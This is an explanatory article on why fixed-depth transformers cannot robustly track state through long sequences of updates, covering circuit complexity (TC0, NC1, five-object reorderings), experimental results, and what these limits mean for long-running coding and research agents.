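# State-tracking limits of transformers and the world models of long-running AI agents

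## What a long-running agent has to keep track of

State tracking means working out the current state of something from its starting state and the changes since. People do it when they follow a chess game from a printed list of moves, or read a script to find out what a variable holds at the end. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often have to do it too. Almost all of them use a neural network design called the transformer, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Theorists have shown that, if a widely held assumption about computation is true, no such network can work out the result of arbitrarily long sequences of some kinds of change in a single run.

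State-tracking limits may hardly matter for a chatbot that answers one short question. They could matter much more for an agent that works through a codebase or a customer's case for thousands of steps, because each step depends on an accurate picture of the current situation.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search or a terminal command. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program, the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into one text, the prompt. The model then responds to the prompt. If it requests a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the command and appends the output to the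 prompt. The model responds to the longer prompt, and the loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call.

The old prompt is always an exact prefix of the new one, so the text only grows. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

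In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a small research agent, Ark, whose whole loop fits in 18 lines of Python, and found the same kind of loop in Codex and in OpenCode, a popular open-source agent. Valente also stresses that language models are stateless. They retain nothing between calls, so the harness has to rebuild and resend the context every time. Ark's context holds the task, any project instructions, a summary of which files the agent has read and whether it has run the tests, and a full record of only the four latest steps. At step 300 of a run by an agent like this, the model has to infer the state of the codebase from that text or by reading the files again.

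### State, estimate and world model

The state of an environment, a program or a conversation is the set of facts that determine what is true in it now and what can happen next. For a coding agent, the state includes which files exist, what they contain and which tests pass. An update is an event or action that changes the state, such as when the agent edits a file or a colleague deletes one.

The state is usually much smaller than the history behind it. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, give the example of an access log, which may run to a thousand lines. Only a few facts from it determine whether a service may change a database: which grant or withdrawal of permission took effect most recently, how senior its issuer was, when it expires, which groups the service belongs to, and whether the database is currently accepting changes.

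An agent rarely has the state itself. It has a state estimate, meaning whatever it currently takes the state to be, whether that sits in the network's internal activations, in text or in a file. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, give the formal version, which comes from the theory of decisions under partial information:

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

The belief b_t assigns each possible state s the probability that the world is in that state at step t, given the history h_t of actions and observations so far. An agent can have a complete record of what it did and still lack a coherent view of the present. Luo and colleagues mention a robot whose notes list a microwave as both open and closed, so it is unclear whether the robot must open the door before putting a mug inside.

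Conversations have states too. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, report a game in which a user asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer each guess with "higher" or "lower". The model answered "lower" to 60 and then to 41, which left the numbers from 1 to 40, but it answered "higher" to the next guess, 70. It had only two earlier answers to combine, so the error is weak evidence for any limit on long sequences, but it shows that a model's estimate of the state can be wrong even when the prompt contains the full history.

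Researchers use the phrase "world model" in different ways. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a world model as learned dynamics that predict the next state from the current state and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also requires an internal belief about the present, so that the agent can both "infer what is currently the case" and imagine what could happen next. This broader definition suits long-running agents better. It includes both the agent's state estimate and its knowledge of how updates change the state.

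A language model can know the rules of a task and still lose track of its current state, much as a person playing blindfold chess can know every rule and forget where a knight stands. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, placed three people on a line, had pairs of them swap positions, and asked whether one stood to the left or right of another. GPT-3.5, already an old model by then, was right 95 percent of the time before any swap and 54 percent after one swap, which is close to guessing. GPT-4o stayed at 96 percent or better through ten swaps.

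More recent experiments with harder material show a similar gap in small models. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave models a stream of events that each reorder five items and asked for the resulting order. Without written reasoning, a 0.8-billion-parameter model was right in 296 of 299 cases with one event and in 2 of 299 with two. A 27-billion-parameter model was right in 3 of 100 cases with two events, and typically repeated the latest event as if it were the new state. In Guo and Guo's access logs, a 14-billion-parameter model read 35,743 of 35,744 single lines correctly, but when it had to judge permissions from a log of 256 events, its accuracy was 0.48, about the same as guessing (0.5). Size and training matter a lot here, since a 120-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 0.95 on logs of that length.

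In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested whether agents lose track of the state before they take a bad action. They ran agents in three simulated environments (moving objects between rooms and containers, getting through locked doors, chaining tool calls) and compared each agent's written estimate of the state with the true state at every step. They counted an estimate as lost once its agreement with the truth, averaged over a short window, fell below one half. In 71 to 78 percent of failed runs near the level of difficulty where success collapsed, the agent lost the state before its first invalid action, by a median of two steps. The invalid action came first in at most 3 percent. Both models, claude-haiku-4-5 and gpt-4o-mini, are small and no longer recent, so the order of events is more likely to carry over to current agents than the difficulty at which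 these ones broke down.

### Five variables and three lines

A short program shows why some updates are harder to follow than others. Five variables start with the values 1 to 5, and each of three lines swaps the values of two variables. In Python, `a, b = b, a` gives `a` the old value of `b` and `b` the old value of `a`.

| After | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
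| `a, b = b, a` | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| `b, c = c, b` | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| `c, e = e, c` | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The value 1 starts in `a`, moves to `b`, then to `c`, and ends in `e`. If the same three lines run from last to first, the variables end up as 5, 1, 2, 4, 3, and the value 1 ends in `b`. So a reader who knows which swaps took place, but not their order, cannot say what `e` holds. Knowing the last line is not enough either, because it gives `e` whatever `c` held at that moment, which depends on both earlier lines.

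No line changes the variable `d`, however, so finding its value takes a single look back to the start. The same goes for a variable that a program overwrites with a plain number, where only the latest assignment counts. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates along these lines into four levels: constants that a program sets once, variables that it resets to new values, variables that it changes by reference to themselves (`x = x + 5`), and, at the top level, variables that take their values from one another, as in a swap. Swaps also occur outside programming. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) compares a swap in a five-element Python list with a story about five people trading coins, which has the same structure.

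A second way to get the answer, which doesn't require knowing any starting values, is to merge the three lines into a single rule: `a` takes the old `b`, `b` the old `c`, `c` the old `e`, `e` the old `a`, and `d` stays the same. Merging updates like this is called combining them. It allows a shortcut, because different people could merge different stretches of a long program at the same time and then combine the results.

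### How the two kinds of network process a sequence

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, the network holds a list of numbers called activations, which pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the activations of earlier positions, with learned weights that determine how much each one contributes. The layer then transforms the result at each position separately. Each layer processes all positions in a prompt in parallel. After the final layer, the model uses the activations at the last position to predict the next token. One such run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model repeats this process, adding one token to the text each time.

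Attention is very good at lookup. Mozer and colleagues give the example of the "latch" problem, where a network must remember one piece of information from early in a sequence until much later. Researchers struggled with it in the 1990s, but it is trivial for a transformer, which can still attend to the early token. Finding `d` in the program is the same kind of problem.

Following the value 1 through three swaps is harder. Information in a transformer travels from earlier positions to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, never back down. Suppose the network's tenth layer works out the values of the variables after the first line. Only layers above the tenth can use that result to process the second line, and only layers higher still can use the second result to process the next line. Mozer and colleagues describe the state as moving deeper into the stack with each update until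 the layers run out. Real networks don't have to process updates one at a time, and often they don't. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked inside language models as they processed stories in which objects move in and out of containers, and found no running record of the state. The models gathered the relevant facts in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear.

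A recurrent neural network, the older design, handles a sequence in order and keeps a running state:

s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the input at step t, s_{t-1} is the state after the previous step, and f is the rule the network has learned for combining them into a new state. In the example, s would be the five current values, x would be the next line of code, and applying f would execute that line. The network applies the same f to every line, so a longer program needs more time but no more layers. When Merrill and colleagues trained networks to combine reorderings of five items, a simple recurrent network learned the task with one layer, while transformers with a fixed number of layers did not.

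A recurrent network must fit everything it will need later into a fixed-size state before the question arrives. Each step must also wait for the previous one to finish, so training cannot spread a long text over many processors, as it can with a transformer. Recurrent networks were hard to train for other reasons too, and the transformer, with its parallel design, became the standard.

### From one pass to thousands of steps

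If one forward pass can combine only a limited number of dependent updates, an agent that makes thousands of them might lose track of the state of the world. Whether it does affects how long a task people can safely give it. The theory alone doesn't settle this, because an agent runs many passes and four things can change what each pass has to do.

A model can keep track of state through written reasoning, or chain-of-thought. If it writes "after line 1, a is 2 and b is 1", that text enters the network at the bottom layer like any other input, so the next update can start from there. An agent can also keep notes in memory, though a wrong entry would carry forward as reliably as a correct one. Anthropic describes Claude playing a Pokémon game, keeping tallies in its notes over thousands of steps and continuing from them after its context resets.

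Tools may reduce how much an agent has to track, since it can run a program and print `e` to learn its value. But a tool returns only what the agent asks for. When Valente told Ark to rename a function, Ark changed the definition and the test it could see. The visible tests passed, but another module still used the old name.

The last is the architecture itself. Designers can build recurrence back into transformers, and Mozer and colleagues want the field to do so. They accept that written reasoning gets around the depth limit, but they consider it a wasteful way to keep track of ordinary facts, as if a reader had to keep repeating aloud how two characters in a novel are related.

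## How many updates a transformer can combine in one pass

The limit on a single forward pass comes from circuit complexity, the study of how large and how deep a circuit must be to solve a given problem. A circuit here is a network of simple gates, each of which turns some input bits into one output bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If every gate fires as soon as its inputs are ready, the depth is also the time the circuit takes. Depth therefore measures how much of a computation has to happen in sequence, no matter how much hardware works in parallel.

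### TC0 and NC1

Theorists classify problems by how circuit depth grows with the length of the input, n. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input, but only polynomially, for example as n² or n³. The circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A single gate may read the whole input.

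Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can count, which makes them more powerful than their depth suggests. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) lists multiplication, division, sorting and the addition of n numbers among the problems in TC0.

In NC1, each gate reads only two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n. The base-2 logarithm is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, about 10 for a thousand inputs and 20 for a million. NC1 contains everything in TC0, because a tree of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can replace a majority gate. Most theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved this.

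### Why one forward pass stays inside TC0

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a TC0 circuit can reproduce a forward pass of any transformer with a fixed number of layers. Their argument handles one layer at a time. The layer first computes attention scores between positions by multiplying and adding numbers. It then turns the scores into weights using exponentials and a division, and uses the weights to average over all earlier positions, which means summing up to n numbers. Finally, it does a fixed amount of arithmetic at each position separately. Circuits with majority gates can do each of these operations in constant depth, so a layer needs a constant number of gate levels, and a fixed stack of layers needs a larger constant number. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper, because the circuit handles the extra positions in parallel.

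The proof assumes that the network stores each number with about log n bits of precision, which lets it average over n positions accurately enough to count. If the precision stays constant instead, and the network rounds after every operation, a forward pass falls into a smaller class called AC0, which has no majority gates. AC0 circuits cannot solve parity, the problem of telling whether a long row of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Real models store their numbers in a fixed number of bits, so the usual assumption overstates what they can compute. TC0 may also overstate it, because theorists conjecture that TC0 contains problems that no transformer of this kind can solve, according to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026).

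### Why five objects are enough

The standard hard case is tracking five objects through a sequence of reorderings. Theorists call this the word problem of S5, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five things. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) describes a version of it, the shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and the player has to say where it is after a series of moves. The paper contrasts the game with keeping a running total of numbers modulo 3. A transformer can compute that total in one forward pass because the order of the numbers doesn't matter and it only has to count.

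The five-object problem is NC1-complete, meaning that it is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 can be reduced to it. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) gives a short proof that it is in NC1. A circuit can combine two reorderings into one by looking up the result in a fixed table, which takes a constant number of gates. A tree of these lookups combines neighbouring reorderings in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one remains. The number of rounds is the logarithm of the sequence's length.

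David Barrington proved the harder half in the 1980s by building logic out of reorderings. Suppose a sequence A moves the five objects in a known way if some condition is true and leaves them in place if it is false. A second sequence, B, does the same for a second condition. A combined sequence applies A, then B, then undoes A, then undoes B. If either condition is false, the remaining moves cancel and the objects end where they started. If both are true and the order of A and B matters, some objects end up elsewhere, so the combined sequence computes the "and" of the two conditions. Adding one fixed reordering at the end gives "not", and these two operations are enough to imitate any NC1 circuit. Each level of the circuit makes the sequence at most about four times as long, so a circuit of depth log n becomes a sequence of roughly 4^(log n) = n² reorderings, which is polynomial in n.

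The trick fails with four or fewer objects, because do-and-undo sequences of this kind always cancel completely after a few levels of nesting. Mathematicians call such groups of reorderings solvable, and TC0 circuits can track sequences of any length drawn from them. Five is the smallest number of objects for which the nesting can continue indefinitely without everything cancelling.

If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five objects through sequences of reorderings of every length, a TC0 circuit could too. Every problem in NC1 converts into this one, so TC0 would then contain all of NC1. Therefore, if TC0 ≠ NC1, no such transformer exists. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit as a lack of power to "robustly represent" state tracking. The word "robustly" matters because a given transformer may still handle short sequences perfectly.

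### The unproved assumption

The separation of TC0 from NC1 appears to be unproved as of early December 2026, although AI systems settled a very large number of open problems that autumn. In August, *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still listed the separation as open. In *Open No More* (2026), an October post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow described OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, several of them in theoretical computer science. The separation is not among the results he singled out. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Fortnow called it the year's most important result in the field, but wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the same blog, that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1.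 Lee, writing on 18 November, still treated TC0 ≠ NC1 as a standard conjecture.

TC0 ≠ NC1 is hard to prove because a proof has to rule out every possible constant-depth circuit. Fortnow makes a similar point about P versus NP in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), noting that a proof would have to show, among other things, that every possible setting of a neural network's weights fails. The known lower bounds for TC0 are weak. According to *TC0 wires*, a depth-d circuit with majority gates needs at least about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to compute parity, with c ≈ 2.41. For a million inputs and a depth of five, that is roughly 1.2 million wires, hardly more than one per input. But a modest improvement might be enough. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that proving a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, for every c above 1, would establish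 TC0 ≠ NC1.

A proof that TC0 = NC1 would be a great surprise. It would show that constant-depth circuits can track five objects, but transformers might still be unable to implement those circuits if they are weaker than TC0, as theorists suspect. For networks with constant precision, the limit on state tracking doesn't depend on a conjecture. Parity is a small state-tracking problem, in which each 1 swaps two objects and each 0 leaves them alone, and AC0 circuits provably cannot solve it.

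### One layer per update, or ten for a thousand

Each dependent update pushes the state at least one layer higher. Mozer and colleagues illustrate the effect with a conversation about Fred, who takes a fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Lepori and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's early layers mix the word's two meanings, and that only deeper layers settle on the river. Suppose the model settles at the sixth layer. When the user then asks whether Fred will find a cash machine there, the first five layers process the question without access to that conclusion, and the model may answer as if Fred had gone to a financial institution. This takes only two dependent inferences, yet the model that Lepori and colleagues studied, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, made errors on it.

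On this picture a network with 60 layers could follow about 60 dependent updates, and an agent that had to follow 1,000 in one pass would have no hope. But a network can also merge updates in pairs, like the three lines of code that became a single rule earlier. With eight updates, the first round merges the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time, which leaves four rules. The second round leaves two and the third leaves one. Every extra round doubles the number of updates the network can combine:

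| Updates | Rounds of pairwise merging |
|---|---|
| 8 | 3 |
| 1,000 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that transformers can exploit this. If the number of layers grows as log n, they can recognise any regular language. That means they can answer any yes-or-no question about a sequence that a machine with a fixed, finite set of states could answer in one read from start to end. The five-object problem is in this family and needs 120 states. Mozer and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof by Fagnou and colleagues that one entity-tracking task with n changes requires log n + 1 layers, or 11 for 1,000 changes. Current models have several dozen layers. A round may take more than one layer, but even so, the theorem alone does not rule out a large model combining thousands of updates in a single pass.

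The table does not show how large an update can become when the network merges updates in pairs. The network merges the 500th and 501st updates before it has computed the state that the first 499 produce, so the merged update has to be a rule that is correct for every possible starting state. With five objects, this rule is easy to store. Lee's software represents it as a single integer and merges two rules by looking up the result in a 120-by-120 table. For a state with many parts that affect one another, the rule can be far larger than the state. Mozer and colleagues therefore limit the shortcut to update functions "of a certain form".

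They also point out that the 2025 proof shows only that someone could construct a suitable network, not that training would find it. He and colleagues tested this with small transformers, trained from scratch on the 60 reorderings of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce (a group called A5, which is just as hard as S5). During training, the networks received the correct running answer at every position. Without any written steps, a network with 2 layers tracked about the first 8 updates correctly, one with 4 layers tracked about 30, and one with 8 layers tracked about 110.

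Processing one update per layer would have given 2, 4 and 8, so these networks had clearly learned to merge updates. Each added layer nearly doubled their reach between 2 and 4 layers but extended it by less than 40 percent between 4 and 8, so they fell short of perfect doubling. The last result may be an underestimate because the longest sequences had 128 updates. Three sizes of small network are also weak evidence for how large ones would perform.

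A second experiment in the same paper shows more plainly that training can miss a solution that exists. In it, He and colleagues gave 4-layer networks a different 60-state problem, built from a solvable group, which a TC0 circuit can solve perfectly at any length. On sequences of 128 updates, the networks were right only a quarter of the time. They had learned the part of the answer that depends only on how many times each update occurs, which narrows the 60 states to 4, and guessed among those.

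### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies as sequences grow without limit, so it does not give a length at which a particular model must fail. For any single length, some circuit gets every case right, if only because a large enough circuit can contain a table of all the answers. Lee also cautions that the bound does not establish why a model makes errors on finite inputs. For example, it does not explain why the 27-billion-parameter model described earlier got only 3 of 100 two-event sequences right, because two updates need a single round of merging and the model has far more than enough layers for that.

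He et al. found the same thing with a different test. They described A5 tracking to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters as a series of rotations of an object, and made the models answer immediately. No model was right more than 3 percent of the time at any length from 4 to 16 rotations, and guessing would be right 1.7 percent of the time. But the models did equally badly on two easier problems that TC0 circuits can solve, including one in which the order of the updates makes no difference. If the proven limit had caused the failures, the models should have done better on the easier problems. They either hadn't learned to combine updates of this kind or couldn't do it from a description in the prompt.

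The basic theorem also covers only the worst case. It guarantees that a fixed transformer fails on some long sequence, which would matter little if such sequences were rare. For A5, however, the gap between worst case and average case almost disappears. He and colleagues build on a 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, and the central idea is a way to disguise a sequence. Take any sequence of reorderings g₁, g₂, …, gₙ and choose random reorderings h₀, h₁, …, hₙ. Then replace each gᵢ with

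hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ

where h⁻¹ undoes h. When all the new reorderings come together, each h in the middle meets its own inverse and cancels, so only h₀ and hₙ are left, at the two ends. The new sequence is completely random, yet anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the answer to the original. So if a circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random sequences, one could run it on many disguised copies of the hardest sequence and work out the right answer from the pattern of its replies. Under a slightly stronger form of the usual assumption, this means that constant-depth circuits can do no better than guess on long random sequences from A5. With all 120 reorderings they can do a little better, because they can count whether the number of swaps is odd or even and so rule out half of the answers.

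An agent's updates are not random reorderings like those in a shell game, so this does not translate into an error rate for real work. A file, for example, may change once and then stay the same for 500 steps. The theorem also applies only to a model that answers in one pass or a fixed number of passes. A model that writes intermediate results makes a new pass for each token, so the bound no longer holds. Lee's 27-billion-parameter model went from 3 to 96 correct answers out of 100 when it could write out its steps.

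### How much current models do without writing

The theorem gives no number for any particular model, so the practical limit has to be measured. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, popularised a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. The no-chain-of-thought version applies the same measure to a model that must answer immediately. "Think Fast", a study with data up to April 2026, assembled a suite of benchmarks for this purpose and estimated GPT-5.5's 50 percent horizon at 3.0 minutes. Its median forecast was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

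In September 2026 the same team ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks and published the results as *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. The prompt told the model to give its answer as the very first token of its reply, and the logs showed no hidden reasoning. Their best guess for the 50 percent horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. If that is right, the model passed the 2028 forecast more than a year early. The scores rose most on some of the tasks that seem to need several dependent steps:

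| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| Tower of London (planning moves) | 37 | 70 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The estimate is shaky. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, so the suite had too few hard tasks left to show where the model fails. A direct fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper bound. To get a more plausible figure, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had saturated gave 9 minutes instead. One reader objected that the assumed zeros had no clear basis, and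 the team agreed the approach was not very principled. Other versions of the assumption, however, kept the median between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. The UK AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone.

Even an exact figure would be weak evidence of how many updates the model can combine. A person may spend 20 minutes on a mathematics problem because recall and arithmetic are slow, while a network does much of that work in parallel. The team found some evidence of this when they added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question as meaningless filler, and Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. Such filler gives the network more positions to compute with, which adds width but not depth, as He and colleagues explain. So at least some of the minutes in the horizon measure parallel work, which the theorem does not restrict.

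The lookup benchmark is more relevant. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error, which shows that a current model can carry out ten dependent steps in one pass. But several dozen layers could easily do that at one step per layer, so the result doesn't show whether the model merges steps in pairs. A direct test would keep the model fixed and lengthen a shell game until the model's accuracy collapsed, as He and colleagues did with their small networks. GPT-5.5 and Astra are different networks, so more layers, better training or a change of architecture could each explain the improvement from one to the other without contradicting the theorem.

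The jump undermines forecasts that treat the amount of silent computation in a pass as small and nearly constant, since it may have grown at least fivefold between two generations of models. But at an 80 percent success rate, Astra's horizon on the short-answer tasks falls to about a minute and a half, and an agent that relied on silent tracking at each of several thousand steps would need to be right far more than 80 percent of the time.

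## Which agent tasks contain the hard kind of tracking

Few of the updates in an agent's work reorder items the way a shell game does. More often, a setting gets a new value, a purchase reduces a budget, or a command switches a feature on. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that a few kinds of basic parts are enough to build any system with a finite number of states. The four levels of update in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* correspond to these parts: a switch that changes only once, a memory cell that keeps the latest value, a counter that wraps around like a clock, and groups of reorderings that can't be broken down into counters. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a tracking problem with finitely many states lies outside TC0 only if it needs reorderings of this last kind.

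### From settings to programs

| What an update does | Example | How to find the current value | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a value once | The deadline in the user's request | Look up the only entry | AC0 |
| Overwrites a value | The log level in a configuration file | Look up the latest entry | AC0 |
| Toggles a value | Which of two servers is live, if every release swaps them | Check whether the number of swaps is odd or even | TC0 |
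| Adds to a total | The money left in a budget | Add up all the amounts | TC0 |
| Reorders five or more items | Which of five servers has which role after a series of swaps | Apply the swaps in order, or merge them | NC1-complete |
| Runs any program with growing memory | The output of a script that the agent has not run | Run it step by step | P-complete |

Merrill and colleagues illustrate toggling with a light switch. Missing a single flip gives the wrong answer, but the order of the flips doesn't matter. One of Rezaee and colleagues' tests also involves lights, but each switch turns particular lights on or off rather than toggling them. Only the last press that affects a room matters, so the task is a lookup.

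Totals are easy for a similar reason, since amounts can be added in any order. Rezaee and colleagues also tried a version of their test with three people on a line in which people moved a number of places ("moves 5 units to the left") instead of swapping positions. Models that wrote out their reasoning did better on this version, although it requires arithmetic. The models collected each person's moves and added them up separately, out of sequence, which is impossible with swaps because every swap involves two people. A budget loses this advantage if the payment system rejects purchases that exceed the balance. The order then matters, because whether a purchase goes through depends on the ones before it.

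Tracking swaps is the hard kind of problem only when there are at least five objects. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 performed close to chance after one swap among three people.

Real programs can be harder to track than any of this, because they create new variables and files as they run, so the number of possible states grows with the length of the run. Simulating an arbitrary program for a given number of steps is P-complete, which means that every problem solvable in polynomial time reduces to it. Merging updates in pairs no longer helps much, because the merged rules become too large. Most theorists believe the conjecture NC ≠ P, which implies that P-complete problems have no circuits whose depth grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. If so, ten extra layers for a thousand steps would not be enough. Designers cannot simply remove this limit. In *Olmo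 Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues point out that an architecture able to solve all such problems in one pass could not train in parallel over long texts.

### Tracking and recall in code

*Olmo Hybrid* compares two short Python programs, each ending with a blank for the model to fill in. The tracking program gives five variables the values 0 to 4, then reassigns them in many lines such as `a, c = c, e`, and the model must fill in the final value of `a`. The recall program defines a long list of bits and sets `a = 36`, and the model must fill in the value of `bits[a]`.

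A transformer can solve the recall program at any length by lookup, while a recurrent network runs out of memory once the list is long enough. The reverse is true of the tracking program, at least when its lines swap values. The printed line copies instead. It discards the old value of `a` and leaves `c` and `e` equal, so a program that repeated it would soon have the same value in all three variables. The paper's formal version of the problem uses true swaps. When Merrill and colleagues trained small networks on both tasks, the transformer was perfect on recall, but its tracking accuracy dropped quickly as the number of updates grew. The recurrent network tracked almost perfectly but lost recall accuracy on long lists.

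A third program combines the two. Five variables hold positions in the list, a series of updates rearranges them, and the task is to find which bit `a` now points to. An agent faces the same problem if it must work out which of five database copies is live after several role swaps, then recall a setting that someone gave that copy hours earlier. A transformer can do the recall, but it looks up the wrong copy if it has lost track of the swaps.

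### The same events in different words

How hard it is to track a chess board depends on how the moves are written. Computer programs often record a move as two squares, the one a piece leaves and the one it reaches, without naming the piece. Merrill and colleagues proved that tracking a board from such a record is NC1-complete. Their proof places a black rook and four black queens in a row and swaps two of them with a fixed sequence of 12 moves. In half of the moves, White only moves a piece back and forth to use up its turns. Repeating this with different pairs can produce any reordering of the five pieces, so finding where the rook ends up solves the five-object problem.

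The standard notation used by human players usually names the type of piece as well. A reader can then often tell what stands on a square by finding the last move that ended there. This may make tracking easier, though Merrill and colleagues did not prove this. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built from 10 million games, uses the two-square notation so that the model, which is given every move but never the board, has to integrate the whole history.

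The same applies to stories. A reader told that "the book goes into box 4" knows where the book is, whatever happened before, but a reader told that "Alice and Carl trade coins" must already know what Carl had to work out what Alice now holds. Merrill and colleagues note that an earlier test of entity tracking falls outside the hard class because of how its updates are worded.

This suggests that an agent should log the result of each change. The entry "server 3 is now the primary" gives a result, while "swapped the primary with the backup" only describes the change. If every entry gives results, the agent needs only the latest one about the primary to know which server it is. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* uses the same conversion in its benchmark, StateBench. It starts from programs full of swaps and makes easier versions by replacing each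 swap with the value it would have copied, while keeping the number of variables and the positions of the updates the same.

### Updates since the last observation

The length of a task says little about how much tracking it requires. What matters is how many dependent updates have happened since the agent last observed the relevant facts or wrote them down. For a fact q at step t, let r be the last step at which its correct value appeared in the agent's context. The tracking load is then

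d = the number of updates after step r that the current value of q depends on

An agent can take 5,000 steps without d ever exceeding 1, while d may reach 200 for a model that must give a variable's final value immediately after reading a 200-line program.

Suppose a coding agent makes 500 edits, 20 in each of 25 files. If it rereads each file just before changing it, d is zero for that file's contents at every edit. If it instead reads each file once at the start and then edits from memory, its last edit to a file has to account for 19 earlier edits without the agent having seen the file since. Most of these are easy to track. If an edit replaced a whole function, the agent can look up the new text in the transcript. To find where a function now begins, it mainly has to add up the lines that earlier edits inserted or deleted above it.

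The hard case would arise if all 500 edits swapped entries in one list of five request handlers, which the program runs from top to bottom. Before the last edit, an agent working from memory would have to combine 499 swaps to know which handler runs first. Merging the swaps in pairs would take nine rounds, and a large model has enough layers for that. But the best of the small networks that He and colleagues trained on such reorderings could combine only about 110. The agent could instead read the order directly from the file.

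Rereading a 2,000-token file before each of 500 edits adds a million tokens to the agent's input. Rereading it before every tenth edit adds 100,000 and keeps d at nine or below.

An observation resets the count only for the facts it shows. If an agent prints the variable `e` and then runs a line that assigns the value of `c` to `e`, it also needs the history of `c`, and it may not have checked `c` for 300 updates. A large state does not necessarily mean a large d. Mozer and colleagues note that a network can update separate parts of a state independently, such as the locations of two people who move around a city without meeting. They also credit much of the transformer's success to its ability to re-examine the history, which often turns a tracking problem into a retrieval problem.

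### When nothing records the state

Sometimes there is no record to retrieve. In the number-guessing game described earlier, Gemini 3 Fast contradicted itself on its third answer. Mozer and colleagues report a second game with Gemini 3 Thinking, which reasons before it replies. Its reasoning summary showed that it had picked 42, and it correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. When the user then guessed 42, it answered "lower" again.

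The two failures have different explanations. The Fast model could have played well without a secret number by keeping each answer consistent with the earlier ones. The Thinking model had chosen 42 in its reasoning. Mozer and colleagues say this number was still in its input and fault the model for not using it. But if the chat interface had deleted the reasoning after the first reply, the model would not have had access to the number. The transcript alone does not show whether this happened.

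Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, studied the case where the reasoning is gone. They consider an agent that sees only the public conversation, so that its reply has the form

y_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1}, x_t)

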